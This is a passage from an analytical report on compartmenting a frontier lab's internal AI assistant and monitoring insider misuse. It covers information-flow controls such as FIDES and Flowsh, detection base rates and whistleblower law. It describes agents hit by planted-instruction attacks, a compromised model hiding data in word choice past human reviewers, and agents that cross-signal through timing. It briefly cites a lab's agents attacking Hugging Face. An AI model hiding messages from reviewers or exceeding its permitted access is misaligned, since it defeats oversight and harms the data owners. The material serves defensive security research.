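A fine-tuned model takes the combined label of everything in its training set. If a lab trains an assistant on 10,000 files and one of them belongs to ALPINE, only ALPINE's members should use the assistant. The rule is strict because nobody can tell which answers depend on that one file.

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) proposes using adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model without changing the original. A lab could train one adapter on ALPINE's data and another on SUMMIT's, and load only those that a user's clearance allows. The researchers built three versions and tested them on five public datasets. They measured how much better a model does on a domain's material when the user has access to that domain. If the model does equally well without access, the separation has failed.

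*Role-Conditioned Refusals* objects that work of this kind captures the concept of restriction but not the detailed, overlapping rules of access control in practice. The public datasets also contain nothing like a lab's shared code, where one method may appear in several compartments.

Researchers have tried to avoid adapters by controlling access within a single set of weights. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes assigning restricted knowledge to its own part of a model as nearly impossible without harming the model's general abilities. Its method instead steers the model's internal activity toward permitted answers. This seems too weak to protect an algorithmic secret, since the knowledge remains in the model and only the steering keeps it from being revealed.

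*DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2024) notes that a separate model for each access level may perform poorly because each has little data to learn from. As a compromise, it proposes training two models on different parts of the restricted data and combining the probabilities they give each possible next word, using an average, such as the harmonic mean, that stays close to the smaller number. If one model gives a word a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.001, the harmonic mean is about 0.002. The combined model therefore rarely produces what only one of the two has learned. This could suit a company-wide assistant, but ALPINE's own engineers want the knowledge that it suppresses.

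### Three ways to build it

These parts allow three main designs.

| Design | Security | Cost | Quality of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model with filtered retrieval | Depends on correct checks at every search, memory and tool call | Lowest | Good when the documents are good; the model knows a compartment's methods only from what it fetches |
| One model with an adapter for each compartment | Depends on the same checks, and on loading the right adapters | A training run for each compartment, repeated as its work changes | Probably best on a large compartment's own code; weaker where there is little training data |
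| Separate models and hardware | A mistake in one compartment's software doesn't expose the others | Highest, with idle chips and several systems to maintain | Good within a compartment; questions that span two need a person or a special system |

Removing an adapter is also easier than undoing training on the main model. If ALPINE's owner decides a file should never have been in the training data, the lab can delete or retrain one adapter. *AdapterSwap*, a 2024 design cited in *Permit*, uses adapters both to control access and to remove data.

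A frontier lab may be able to run separate copies of a model more easily than most companies. With 200 gigabytes of memory per chip, one copy of a 2-terabyte model needs at least ten chips. Twenty copies need at least 200, which is 0.2% of a cluster of 100,000. Busy teams would need more, but they would need much of that capacity on a shared system too. However, each extra copy gives thieves another opportunity to steal the weights. A lab could reduce this risk by giving isolated compartments a smaller or older model.

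Separate hardware also closes some covert channels, which are ways to send information through something not meant for communication. Sandhu's example is a program that uses up a computer's memory so that another program can detect the shortage and read it as a signal. Agents in different compartments that share chips could similarly signal each other through response times. Such channels matter much less to an ordinary thief than to a state that has planted someone in the lab.

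Filtered retrieval with a separate index for each label seems the best value for most of a lab's work. Separate systems make more sense for the few compartments where a single missed check could expose a method worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Label creep

The combining rule only raises labels, which leads to label creep. If each question has a 5% chance of drawing on ALPINE, a conversation of 40 questions has an 87% chance of ending with ALPINE on its label, whatever the last question was about. Notes saved from that conversation carry the label into later ones, and in time most of the assistant's memory becomes off limits to most of its users.

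ADEPT-50, an early military system built in the late 1960s and installed at several sites in the Pentagon, had this problem. It gave each new file the highest level and all the categories of the files a user had opened since logging in. Landwehr writes that this could lead to routine overclassification and then to routine downgrading, which would make a mistaken or deliberate downgrade harder to notice. Lab staff who had to approve the release of fifty harmless notes a day would soon stop reading them.

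Starting new conversations and using the lowest label that suits the task will slow label creep. The software can also keep restricted text away from the model until the task requires it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that does this. When a tool returns material that would raise the conversation's label, FIDES stores it under a name such as "email 1" and shows the main model only the name. The main model can pass the stored text to a permitted recipient without reading it. It can also have a second, isolated model answer a question about the text in a fixed form, such as yes or no.

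*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) lets a programmer request isolation by copying a conversation, clearing it, or asking a question inside the copy. It includes a machine-checked proof, in Lean, that every program in its small language satisfies an information-flow guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes.

### Results from working agents

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every planted-instruction attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. Under the same policies, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a simple agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

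Strict policies still prevent some legitimate work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) notes that earlier systems of this kind completed up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo. The paper introduces PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES that shows the agent which labels and rules apply so that it can take them into account when planning. PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than FIDES, which needed up to 1.9 times as many human approvals.

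*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends labels to the command line, where coding agents do much of their work. Commands are hard to judge in advance because one short line may start a dozen programs. The system tracks which files a command opens, holds back the command's changes until it finishes, and stores a label with each file the command writes, so the label persists into later sessions. The comparison below uses GPT-6.2 Sol and an ideal human approver. The permissive sandbox blocks nothing itself and requests approval whenever it can't guarantee that an action is safe.

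| Measure | Permissive sandbox | Flowsh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office tasks completed | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approvals per completed office task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Command-line tasks completed | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Approvals per completed command-line task | 9.7 | 0.4 |

Flowsh took 17% to 34% longer than the sandbox and used 17% to 55% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. When nobody was available to approve anything, it completed 58.8% of the office tasks. It finished all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 6 of the 27 that mixed confidential material with untrusted sources.

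These systems are designed for an honest user, so a lab can't stop insiders simply by installing one. Costa and colleagues trust the user's messages and defend against outsiders who plant instructions in what the agent reads. Some of their policies, and the one Kim and colleagues tested, let an agent send confidential data to someone who isn't cleared for it if no untrusted text has influenced the agent. That exception makes sense when the user owns the data, but it also lets a dishonest user steal it. Kim and colleagues explain how to turn the exception off, and warn that doing so may mean more approvals and fewer completed tasks. Nobody appears to have published results for such a system with a dishonest employee as the user.

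### Summaries that cross the line

There must be some way to lower labels, or compartments could never share results. The usual way is sanitization, which means removing the sensitive parts and giving the rest a lower label. Sandhu treats it as an exception to the lattice, in which information may pass from a high label to a low one only through a sanitizing process. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting their agent lower the confidentiality of data with a user's blanket permission, but decided against it because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation.

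An AI running inside ALPINE could draft these summaries. It would be allowed to read everything it needs there, and a member would review each draft before release. Landwehr doubted in 1981 that a fully general sanitizing program was feasible, though he expected software to sanitize highly formatted data within a few years. Language models can handle ordinary prose much better than the software he had in mind, but they still make mistakes that matter here.

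The draft may reveal too much. In the office tests described earlier, GPT-5 sometimes revealed sensitive items even when told to withhold them. A summary can also be too vague or wrong, and the receiving team may not be able to tell. The person asking might put instructions in the request that cause the model to include more. A compromised model could hide information in its choice of words, as Landwehr describes a program hiding data in the line spacing of a printout.

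A human reviewer will catch some of this but may grow careless. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of its coding agent's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate.

A fixed output format gives better protection than a more careful prompt. Suppose ALPINE releases only a table with one efficiency score for each of five data mixtures, rounded to the nearest 5 from 0 to 100. Each score has 21 possible values, so the table carries about 22 bits (5 × log₂ 21). A two-page recipe is about 40,000 bits of plain text, so it can't fit. Costa and colleagues use the same idea in their labels, which record whether a result is a yes or no, a choice from a list, or free text.

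However, a series of small answers can reveal a lot. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, and someone who knows the field may need fewer. Before each release, ALPINE could give a second model the new draft and everything already sent to that compartment, and test how much of the recipe the model can work out from them.

### Dr. Chen asks again

Dr. Chen, RAND's fictional data researcher, would now begin by putting her question about mixtures of text to the assistant.

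Her session is labeled Restricted, SUMMIT. The assistant searches the common and SUMMIT indexes and finds her team's past results but nothing about the recipe. It doesn't search the ALPINE index, so it can't even hint at what is there. It offers to send her question to the office that handles requests between compartments, as it would for any question it couldn't answer.

Her question contains secrets too, because it lists the mixtures SUMMIT is considering. Under the label rules, it can't go to ALPINE until someone in SUMMIT approves its release. A standard form helps here too, because she enters the five mixtures by their broad proportions and leaves out where the text came from.

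Inside ALPINE, a separate session reads the form and the recipe's test logs and drafts the table of five scores. The draft is labeled Critical, ALPINE. A member of ALPINE checks the scores against the logs, reviews what SUMMIT has already received, and approves a new label of Restricted, SUMMIT. The table then goes into SUMMIT's index, where Dr. Chen's colleagues can find it without asking again.

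The AI does the searching and drafting, which might otherwise have taken an ALPINE engineer an afternoon. Two people still have to give approval, so most of the remaining delay is spent waiting for them. A thief with Dr. Chen's account would get SUMMIT's own files and the table.

### Inside one compartment

None of this limits what a member of ALPINE can do with ALPINE's own files. If the recipe has six parts, all labeled ALPINE, the assistant may combine them for any member, and the answer will have that label too.

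The label rules can also miss a secret that emerges only when pieces of information are combined. In Landwehr's example, a picture of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon" could each be unclassified but top secret together. The lattice computes the pair's label from the labels of its parts, so the pair is labeled unclassified. A lab could add a rule by hand, such as sending any answer that draws on four or more parts of the recipe only to a short list of people. But a user could get around that rule by asking about one part at a time in separate sessions.

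To stop that, the software has to keep a record of what each person has already seen. Sandhu describes a policy of this kind, the Chinese Wall, which David Brewer and Michael Nash devised for consultants. A new consultant may read the files of any bank, but after opening one bank's files he can't open another's. ALPINE could adapt this by dividing its recipe into parts and letting each member open two new parts a quarter. Unlike a cap on the number of documents, this wouldn't hinder someone who reads hundreds of files about one part.

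A patient member could still collect all six parts in a little over six months, and three members working together could do it in a day. The count also has to cover all of a person's accounts and agents together, since an employee with three agents might otherwise get three allowances. Some engineers, such as those who diagnose failed training runs, need the whole recipe to do their jobs. They would need an exemption, so the limit wouldn't apply to the people who could do the most damage.

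## Monitoring what employees ask the assistant

An engineer who needs the whole training recipe for her job can take it, no matter how carefully the lab divides up access through its assistant. To stop her, the lab has to notice what she is doing. An internal assistant makes this easier in one way, because employees type what they want to know into it.

### What a log of questions contains

A file server records that an engineer opened a document at 3:10 p.m. An assistant's log can also include her question, the passages retrieved and the answer. If she asks a colleague over lunch instead, there may be no record.

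The wording of a question helps an investigator, but it seldom shows whether the employee intends to steal secrets. The answer to "Which changes to the recipe saved the most compute, and why?" would be useful to a thief, but the question is also an ordinary one for someone planning next quarter's experiments.

Agents make monitoring harder because one instruction may set off hundreds of searches. The lab has to link each search to the employee and the instruction that started it, or the log will show only that an agent ran the searches.

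The log also contains secrets, because it includes the assistant's answers. An answer labeled ALPINE keeps that label in the log, so a monitoring system that read every employee's questions would need access to every compartment. The lab divided the assistant to avoid having a single account with that much access, and this system would recreate one. The lab could instead run a separate monitor inside each compartment and let each one send out only a name, a time and a short reason for concern.

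### Ways to look for misuse

| Method | What it can catch | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline of normal behavior | Access unlike that of the person's close colleagues | Theft of material the person uses every day |
| Alert on breadth | Someone gathering material from many projects | Theft within one project |
| Review of questions by another model | Requests whose wording or sequence looks odd | Requests that would be reasonable from an honest colleague |
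| Marked answers | The source of a leaked text | Leaks in the thief's own words |
| Canary traps | The source of a leaked detail | Leaks that never come to light |

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a baseline system that Google has used since 2018. One neural network turns facts about an employee, such as her team, meetings and code-review partners, into a list of numbers. Another does the same for a document, based on who has recently opened it. The less the two lists resemble each other, the more suspicious the access. Google has few real thefts to learn from, so it trains the system on normal activity and on made-up examples that pair employees with other people's actions.

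Such a system could score the documents an assistant fetches for an employee, even if the question sounds harmless. But Kantchelian and colleagues write that it can't detect a rogue employee opening sensitive files relevant to her own work. The system also isn't built for AI agents, which have no managers or meetings, so a lab would have to score an agent's searches against the employee it is working for.

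Alerts based on how many projects an employee asks about need similar care. An engineer who diagnoses failed training runs draws on a dozen projects in a normal week, so the lab has to compare her with others who do the same job.

A lab can extend RAND's traceable copies to the assistant's answers by wording them slightly differently for each employee. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences. Thirteen such gaps allow 8,192 versions, enough to give everyone at a company of 5,000 a unique copy, but retyping the text removes the spacing pattern.

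A canary trap avoids this by giving each suspect a different false detail. The lab then waits to see which one leaks. An honest engineer might act on a false training setting, so the lab could more safely plant a detail nobody would use in their work, such as the date of an invented meeting.

Both techniques depend on the lab seeing the leaked material, so they are better suited to leaks to the press than to theft of algorithmic secrets. A rival can use a stolen training method for years without publishing anything about it.

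### Why most alarms are false

Hostile insiders are rare, so even an accurate detector flags mostly loyal people. Suppose 5 of a lab's 5,000 employees are hostile, and a detector flags 90% of hostile staff and 1% of loyal staff. It will flag 4.5 hostile people on average (0.9 × 5) and about 50 loyal ones (0.01 × 4,995). The chance that a flagged person is hostile is

4.5 / (4.5 + 50) ≈ 8%

Repeating the test every month finds nearly all hostile staff within a year, but it also gives each loyal employee twelve chances to be flagged by mistake. If the errors are independent from month to month, 11% of loyal staff will be flagged at least once that year.

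A second signal helps much more if it is independent of the first. For example, one detector could monitor questions to the assistant while an equally accurate one monitors file transfers.

| Rule | Hostile staff flagged | Loyal staff flagged | Share of flagged staff who are hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Twelve monthly tests, flagged at least once | 5.0 | 568 | 0.9% |
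| Two signals, either one enough | 4.95 | 99 | 5% |
| Two signals, both required | 4.05 | 0.5 | 89% |

Real signals are seldom independent. Someone who joins a new project will, for innocent reasons, ask unfamiliar questions and download unfamiliar files in the same week. If the second detector also flagged 30% of the loyal staff flagged by the first, requiring both flags would leave 15 false alarms, and only 21% of the people flagged by both would be hostile.

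Errors also tend to repeat. If the detector flags people because of their jobs, it will flag mostly the same 50 people every month and keep missing the same hostile employee. Monthly testing would then add fewer false alarms than the table suggests, but it would also add few detections.

A rule that requires two signals will also miss anyone who produces only one. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) simulated a careless developer whose only lapse was putting a password in the description of a code change. Because a two-signal rule could never catch him, Flynt recommends a separate check for single events that are serious in themselves.

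### How well detection has worked

In the most realistic published test, fifteen Google employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Some targeted unpublished AI research, source code and model weights. They used their ordinary accounts and chose their own methods. If analysts had checked the ten most suspicious people each day, Google's detection system, Facade, would have found three or four of the fifteen.

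That is a good result for a company with more than 100,000 employees. Ten people a day is less than 0.01% of the workforce, and most detectors would produce far more alerts than analysts could check. Kantchelian and colleagues calculate that a false-positive rate of 0.1% on 10 million events a day would produce 10,000 alerts. Still, the system missed at least eleven of the fifteen, even though all of them were looking outside their own area, which it is designed to detect. Ten checks a day for two weeks would also mean 140 checks, at least 136 of them on people who had done nothing wrong.

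A frontier lab with 5,000 employees could check a much larger share of them. Ten random checks each working day would cover each employee about once every two years on average.

Language models can reduce false alarms, but they also dismiss real attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company of 200 people with both insiders and outside intruders, then had a model review the alerts. The model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw and dismissed 31% to 44% of the real attacks. If those rates held for the 5,000-person lab, a review of the first detector's alerts would leave about 5 loyal people and 2.5 to 3.1 hostile ones still flagged. The share of hostile people among those flagged would rise from 8% to somewhat over a third, but the review would wrongly clear one or two hostile people.

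Canale got better results by having fixed rules send the most serious alerts straight to analysts, so that the model could not close them. The system detected 113 of 128 attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types. There is no public record of assistant misuse to tune the rules with, so a lab should expect a detection rate closer to the lower one at first.

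Flynt tested ten models on 51 simulated days of office records, including chat messages, logins and file copies. During a quiet period at the start, most of the models flagged one of 48 innocent employees, while the worst flagged 39. One in 48 is about 2%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 11%. In a company of 5,000, that range would mean between 3 and more than 500 false alarms.

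The simulation also included an employee named Chris. A malicious colleague had taken over Chris's account after a deceptive phone call. All ten models connected the call to the strange login, but eight still classified Chris as a suspect.

Figures from working security products can look much better. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers graded 1,088 alerts from Microsoft's detection agent and judged 80.1% of them correct. The agent looks for intrusions in general. Its precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for the first stage of a break-in, when an attacker's login can resemble an unusual but innocent one. An insider's login is genuine, so it gives a detector even less evidence of wrongdoing.

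### Why results from simulated companies transfer poorly

Most research on insider detection uses the CERT datasets, which simulate the logins, emails, web visits and file use of an office with a few malicious employees. Flynt cites a comparison in which existing detectors had F1 scores of 0.99 out of 1 on CERT and 0.83 on a newer, more varied simulation. A detector gets a high F1 score only if it finds most of the malicious employees and raises few false alarms.

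The main problem is that CERT's innocent employees are too predictable. Its creators generated normal activity by random sampling, and Kantchelian and colleagues found real employees' activity far more varied, so a detector that raises few false alarms on CERT may raise many at a real company. *Chimera* (2025) adds that the thefts are artificial too. A detector may therefore learn the designers' idea of how a thief behaves. According to *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026), CERT's creators warned against treating such data as a direct proxy for real use. The datasets also predate internal assistants, so they contain no assistant queries.

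Some papers also mistake the simulated data for real data. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026), for example, calls CERT "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset". Its main finding is still useful as a comparison within the simulation. Requiring several kinds of evidence cut false alarms from about 80 a day to 6, and the system found 81% of the insiders.

Accuracy, the share of all judgments that are right, is also a poor measure of how well a monitor works. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested language models on 381 ordinary logs and four containing insider threats. A program that called every log ordinary would be 99% accurate but miss all four threats. The models found all four, but in one case they also flagged just over 10% of the ordinary logs, roughly ten false alarms for each real threat.

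The detectors did worse on real logs. Canale ran them on login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a test team had played the attackers. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, the detectors found the team's activity only once. They had only login records to work with, while the simulated company had 35 kinds of log to compare. An AI lab would have more than login records, but its logs would probably be less complete and tidy than a simulation's.

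A detector's scores can also depend on who an employee is, as well as what they did. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, trained language models to predict each CERT employee's day from a profile and a list of activities, and treated poorly predicted days as suspicious. Using the whole record, the main detector ranked a day of misuse above an ordinary day 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scoring only the activities raised this to 84%. Pairing the same activities with a different person's profile also made them look more suspicious, so the score partly reflected the employee's profile. Angdembay stresses that an alert isn't evidence of misconduct, and found that the usual explanations of why a model flagged someone can depend on the tester's technical choices.

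### Tracing a leak after it happens

An investigation that starts from a known leak avoids much of the base-rate problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarizes a report by The Information, based on one unnamed person, that OpenAI's security team gives the text of news articles about the company's internal affairs to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The model suggests files or channels that contained the information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether this has ever identified a leaker. OpenAI also said it used its models to investigate the hidden recorder.

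The method works best when an article contains several details from different places. If 400 of 5,000 employees could see one detail, 300 another and 200 a third, and the three groups were unrelated, only about one person would be in all three by chance. But groups at work overlap, often heavily, and a list of people with access to all three details leaves out anyone who heard them in conversation. The method also can't distinguish someone who sold a secret from someone who told a reporter about a danger to the public.

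### Privacy, labor law and avoidance

US federal law gives employers wide freedom to monitor work accounts, particularly when staff have agreed to it. New York requires employers to tell new staff in writing about electronic monitoring. Since 2023, employees in California have had the right to learn what personal information a large company collects about them. Federal labor law protects most employees who discuss pay and conditions with one another, and forbids employers from spying on union organizing. A lab that searched its logs for employees asking how to form a union would be taking a serious legal risk.

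European rules are stricter. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had failed to protect an employee whose company read his messages without first telling him how far its monitoring went. In Germany, if a company's staff have elected a works council, the council has a say over technology that can monitor their behavior. The EU's AI Act classifies AI used to monitor and evaluate workers' behavior as high-risk and imposes duties such as human oversight. A lab with offices in San Francisco, London and Zurich may therefore need different monitoring in each.

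Employees may also stop using a tool they think is monitored. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found a sharp fall in visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, although reading them was legal. At a lab, an employee embarrassed to ask a basic question might ask a chatbot on her own phone instead. The lab would then have no record of the question, and a description of its work might end up on another company's servers. OpenAI's logs likewise did not cover the chatbot that Alfozan allegedly used through his spouse's account.

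A lab can make staff less likely to avoid the assistant by telling them what it records, how long it keeps the records and who may read them. It can also keep the logs from managers, so that employees needn't worry that a naive question will affect a performance review.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A rule meant to catch thieves can also be used against people who raise concerns. In October 2026, OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers disagreed publicly about whether that had happened. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both accounts.

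OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details of what the three had done.

The three researchers accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three also wrote that they feared the company's communications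 about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a reasonable rule and enforce it selectively. To judge this, outsiders would need to see the policy, the material the three shared, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar material, none of which is public. The published accounts also don't describe how OpenAI gathered its evidence, so they give no basis for linking the case to monitoring of the company's assistant.

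Twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

Fear of speaking up can damage security as well as safety. The internal warnings at OpenAI that AsiaOne reported, for example, were about weak protection of the company's secrets. An employee who thinks she will lose her job for reporting a problem may also say nothing about a colleague who is copying files.

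### What the law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

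Independent evaluators such as METR aren't on that list, so someone who gives METR confidential information without permission may have no protection under SB 53, even if METR is better placed than a government office to understand it. California's general whistleblower law covers a much wider range of employees, but only when they report a suspected violation of law, and many worrying practices at an AI lab may be legal.

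Federal trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. Securities rules prohibit companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop staff from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report dangers internally. Logs of employees' questions to the assistant can undermine that anonymity. If an employee asks how the reporting channel works and an anonymous report arrives the next day, anyone who can search the logs could guess who wrote it. A lab could put its reporting instructions on a page that staff can read without logging in, require a lawyer's approval before anyone searches the logs for a named employee, and have someone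 outside the security team review those searches afterwards.

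## Should access to internal AI retrieval depend on clearance?

Monitoring misses many thieves and flags many honest employees, so a lab also has to decide what its assistant may show to whom. The case for compartmented retrieval, in which the assistant's index, memory and answers stay within its user's compartments, depends on five premises:

1. A lab's algorithmic secrets matter, and the lab can keep them long enough for protection to be worthwhile.
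2. Insiders would use the assistant to steal them instead of relying on memory, cameras or conversation.
3. The assistant helps a thief more than its logs expose him.
4. Dividing the assistant saves more than it costs in slower research, duplicated work and missed errors.
5. Clearance is the right way to decide who gets in.

The case for restricting access to internal AI retrieval is strong for a few valuable secrets that outsiders are unlikely to rediscover soon, but weak for most of a lab's other work. The weakest part of the case is basing access on clearance. A better test is whether someone is on a list of people who need the secret for their work, with vetting as an extra condition.

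### How long a secret lasts

Secrets also get out without an internal assistant. Researchers change jobs, labs publish, and rivals find the same methods themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. OpenAI restricted its o1 project to a small group, but DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model about four months after o1's preview. Lawfare attributes DeepSeek's success largely to a talented team that devised its own algorithmic innovations. Rivals can also learn from a finished product, and RAND cites a survey of attacks that copy a model's behavior and infer details of its design by sending it many queries.

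Still, compartments can be worth having even if they only delay the loss of a secret. Suppose outsiders discover a secret at an average rate of λ times a year and insiders leak it at an average rate of μ times a year. If both rates are steady, the secret's expected life in years is

1 / (λ + μ)

The table assumes that insiders leak a secret once every two years on average (μ = 0.5), and that compartments halve this rate.

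| Average time until outsiders find it | Expected life without compartments | Expected life with compartments | Time gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 2.7 months | 2.8 months | 5 days |
| 1 year | 8.0 months | 9.6 months | 1.6 months |
| 3 years | 14.4 months | 20.6 months | 6.2 months |

The leak rate is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Putting information in a restricted compartment might be worthwhile for a method that competitors can't infer from the product, or for a record of expensive failures, but not for a trick they will find by next quarter.

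Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a historical example in Situational Awareness. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. Early the next year a German physicist measured graphite incorrectly, and the German project chose heavy water instead. The Germans had no published figures that might have exposed the mistake. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed their effort. Some historians disagree, because another German physicist identified the impurities that had spoiled the measurement, and officials thought purer graphite would cost too much. Still, the example suggests that a secret is more likely to last when rivals would need a difficult experiment to find it.

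### Finding a secret and carrying it out

A thief may not need the assistant, since someone on the team that wrote a recipe already knows it. RAND's experts worried most about human intelligence operations. A compartmented assistant would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files through a notes app, or the accused TSMC employees, who allegedly let someone photograph their screens.

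However, those are ways of getting information out of a company. An assistant helps at an earlier stage, when an insider has to find and understand other teams' work. Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan went through the same two stages, using a staff tool to locate meetings and a recorder to capture them. So the second premise is too broad. Compartments can limit what an insider gets from outside his own project, although they do very little about what he takes from inside it.

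If a lab divides the assistant's access by clearance but leaves the files open, an employee can copy them to a laptop and search them with another model. The lab has to change the files' access lists first, and the assistant's limits should follow from those lists.

### Evidence against a thief

A thief who asks the assistant leaves a record of his questions, but he might leave none if the lab denied him access and he asked colleagues instead. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article about export controls and AI staff, recommends logging the inputs and outputs of a lab's internal models because a model can generate sensitive information on demand, which a record of opened files would miss.

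But logs are most useful once someone suspects a theft, and detection before then is poor, as Google's test with fifteen volunteers showed.

If an AI assistant helps a thief collect more secrets, the lab has to catch him more often to keep its expected losses the same. Suppose a thief without an assistant could collect one secret, and the lab has a 10% chance of catching him before he hands it over. He delivers 0.9 secrets on average. If the assistant lets him collect four, the lab would have to catch him 77.5% of the time to bring the average to 0.9. A log may also deter some people from trying, which would lower the detection rate the lab needs, but probably not to a rate that detectors have achieved.

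Compartments would also make the logs more useful. In a lab where everyone may ask about everything, a question about another team's recipe is routine. If only 12 people may see the recipe, repeated attempts by anyone else are rare enough for someone to investigate each one.

### Speed, duplication and missed errors

The burden of dividing an assistant by clearance is the hardest part to estimate because nobody has published measurements of it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on unreleased models, says that RAND's highest security level would be too expensive for any single company. It also says that strict measures could slow development and deter recruits used to Silicon Valley's openness.

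Missed errors may do more harm than slow answers. Suppose a training run fails, and the log that would explain the failure is in a compartment that the engineers' assistant can't search. If this delays the lab's main model by two weeks once a year, the lab loses about 0.46 months of progress that year. To offset this, compartments would have to reduce the yearly chance of losing a nine-month lead by about 5 percentage points (0.46 divided by 9). A lab with hundreds of compartments might have many such delays. A lab with five, each holding one method, would have fewer, and it could give on-call engineers temporary access in an emergency.

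Duplicated work matters mainly when it uses a lot of computation. Ten engineers who spend a month rebuilding something that already exists use less than 0.02% of the yearly labor of a 5,000-person lab, but a large experiment that repeats another team's failure can occupy thousands of chips. To prevent this, a compartment's members could review proposals for the largest experiments and tell the proposer only whether to talk to them first.

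In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects the government to demand a security crackdown eventually, and argues that a lab that has tightened its rules gradually will suffer less than one that starts from nothing. His argument is most convincing for buildings and screening programs, which RAND also advises labs to start early. Software compartments are quicker to set up, so a lab can begin with two or three, measure the delays they cause, and add more only if they are worth the delay.

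### Three meanings of clearance

"Clearance" can mean approval by a government or by a lab, and people sometimes use it loosely to mean being on a project's access list. Each of the three tests something different.

Before granting a clearance, the US government runs an investigation that no company could match, because officials can check intelligence records. But the government classifies only information that it owns, produces or controls, which normally excludes a company's training recipe. A clearance therefore has no formal bearing on who may read the recipe. A cleared employee who leaked it might face trade secret charges, but not charges of leaking classified information. To get clearances for its staff, a company also needs a government sponsor, usually through classified work, and non-citizens are generally ineligible.

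Slow clearance is another problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that existing hiring and clearance procedures can't bring outside AI experts into government as fast as a crisis would require. A lab that suddenly wanted clearances for hundreds of researchers would probably face similar delays.

A lab can instead run its own vetting. Just Security proposes matching the checks to the harm an employee could do. Most staff would need only a check of their legal status and of government watchlists. People who query unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would get a closer review of their foreign contacts. The few who could move model weights or disable a model's safeguards would get the strictest checks, based on government guidelines that consider factors such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability. The proposal doesn't specify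 a group for people with access to several training recipes, but the strictest seems right.

California law complicates such vetting. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told US senators that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. Federal help may avoid some of these problems. A June 2026 presidential memorandum lists personnel vetting among the forms of support that agencies may offer AI companies. The government could then keep the sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation.

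Under need-to-know, which a project's access list puts into practice, access depends on a person's current work, not their trustworthiness. Three difficult cases show how much the choice of criterion matters.

| Person | Government clearance alone | Lab vetting alone | Project list alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cleared and vetted researcher with no need for the method | Gets in | Gets in | Kept out |
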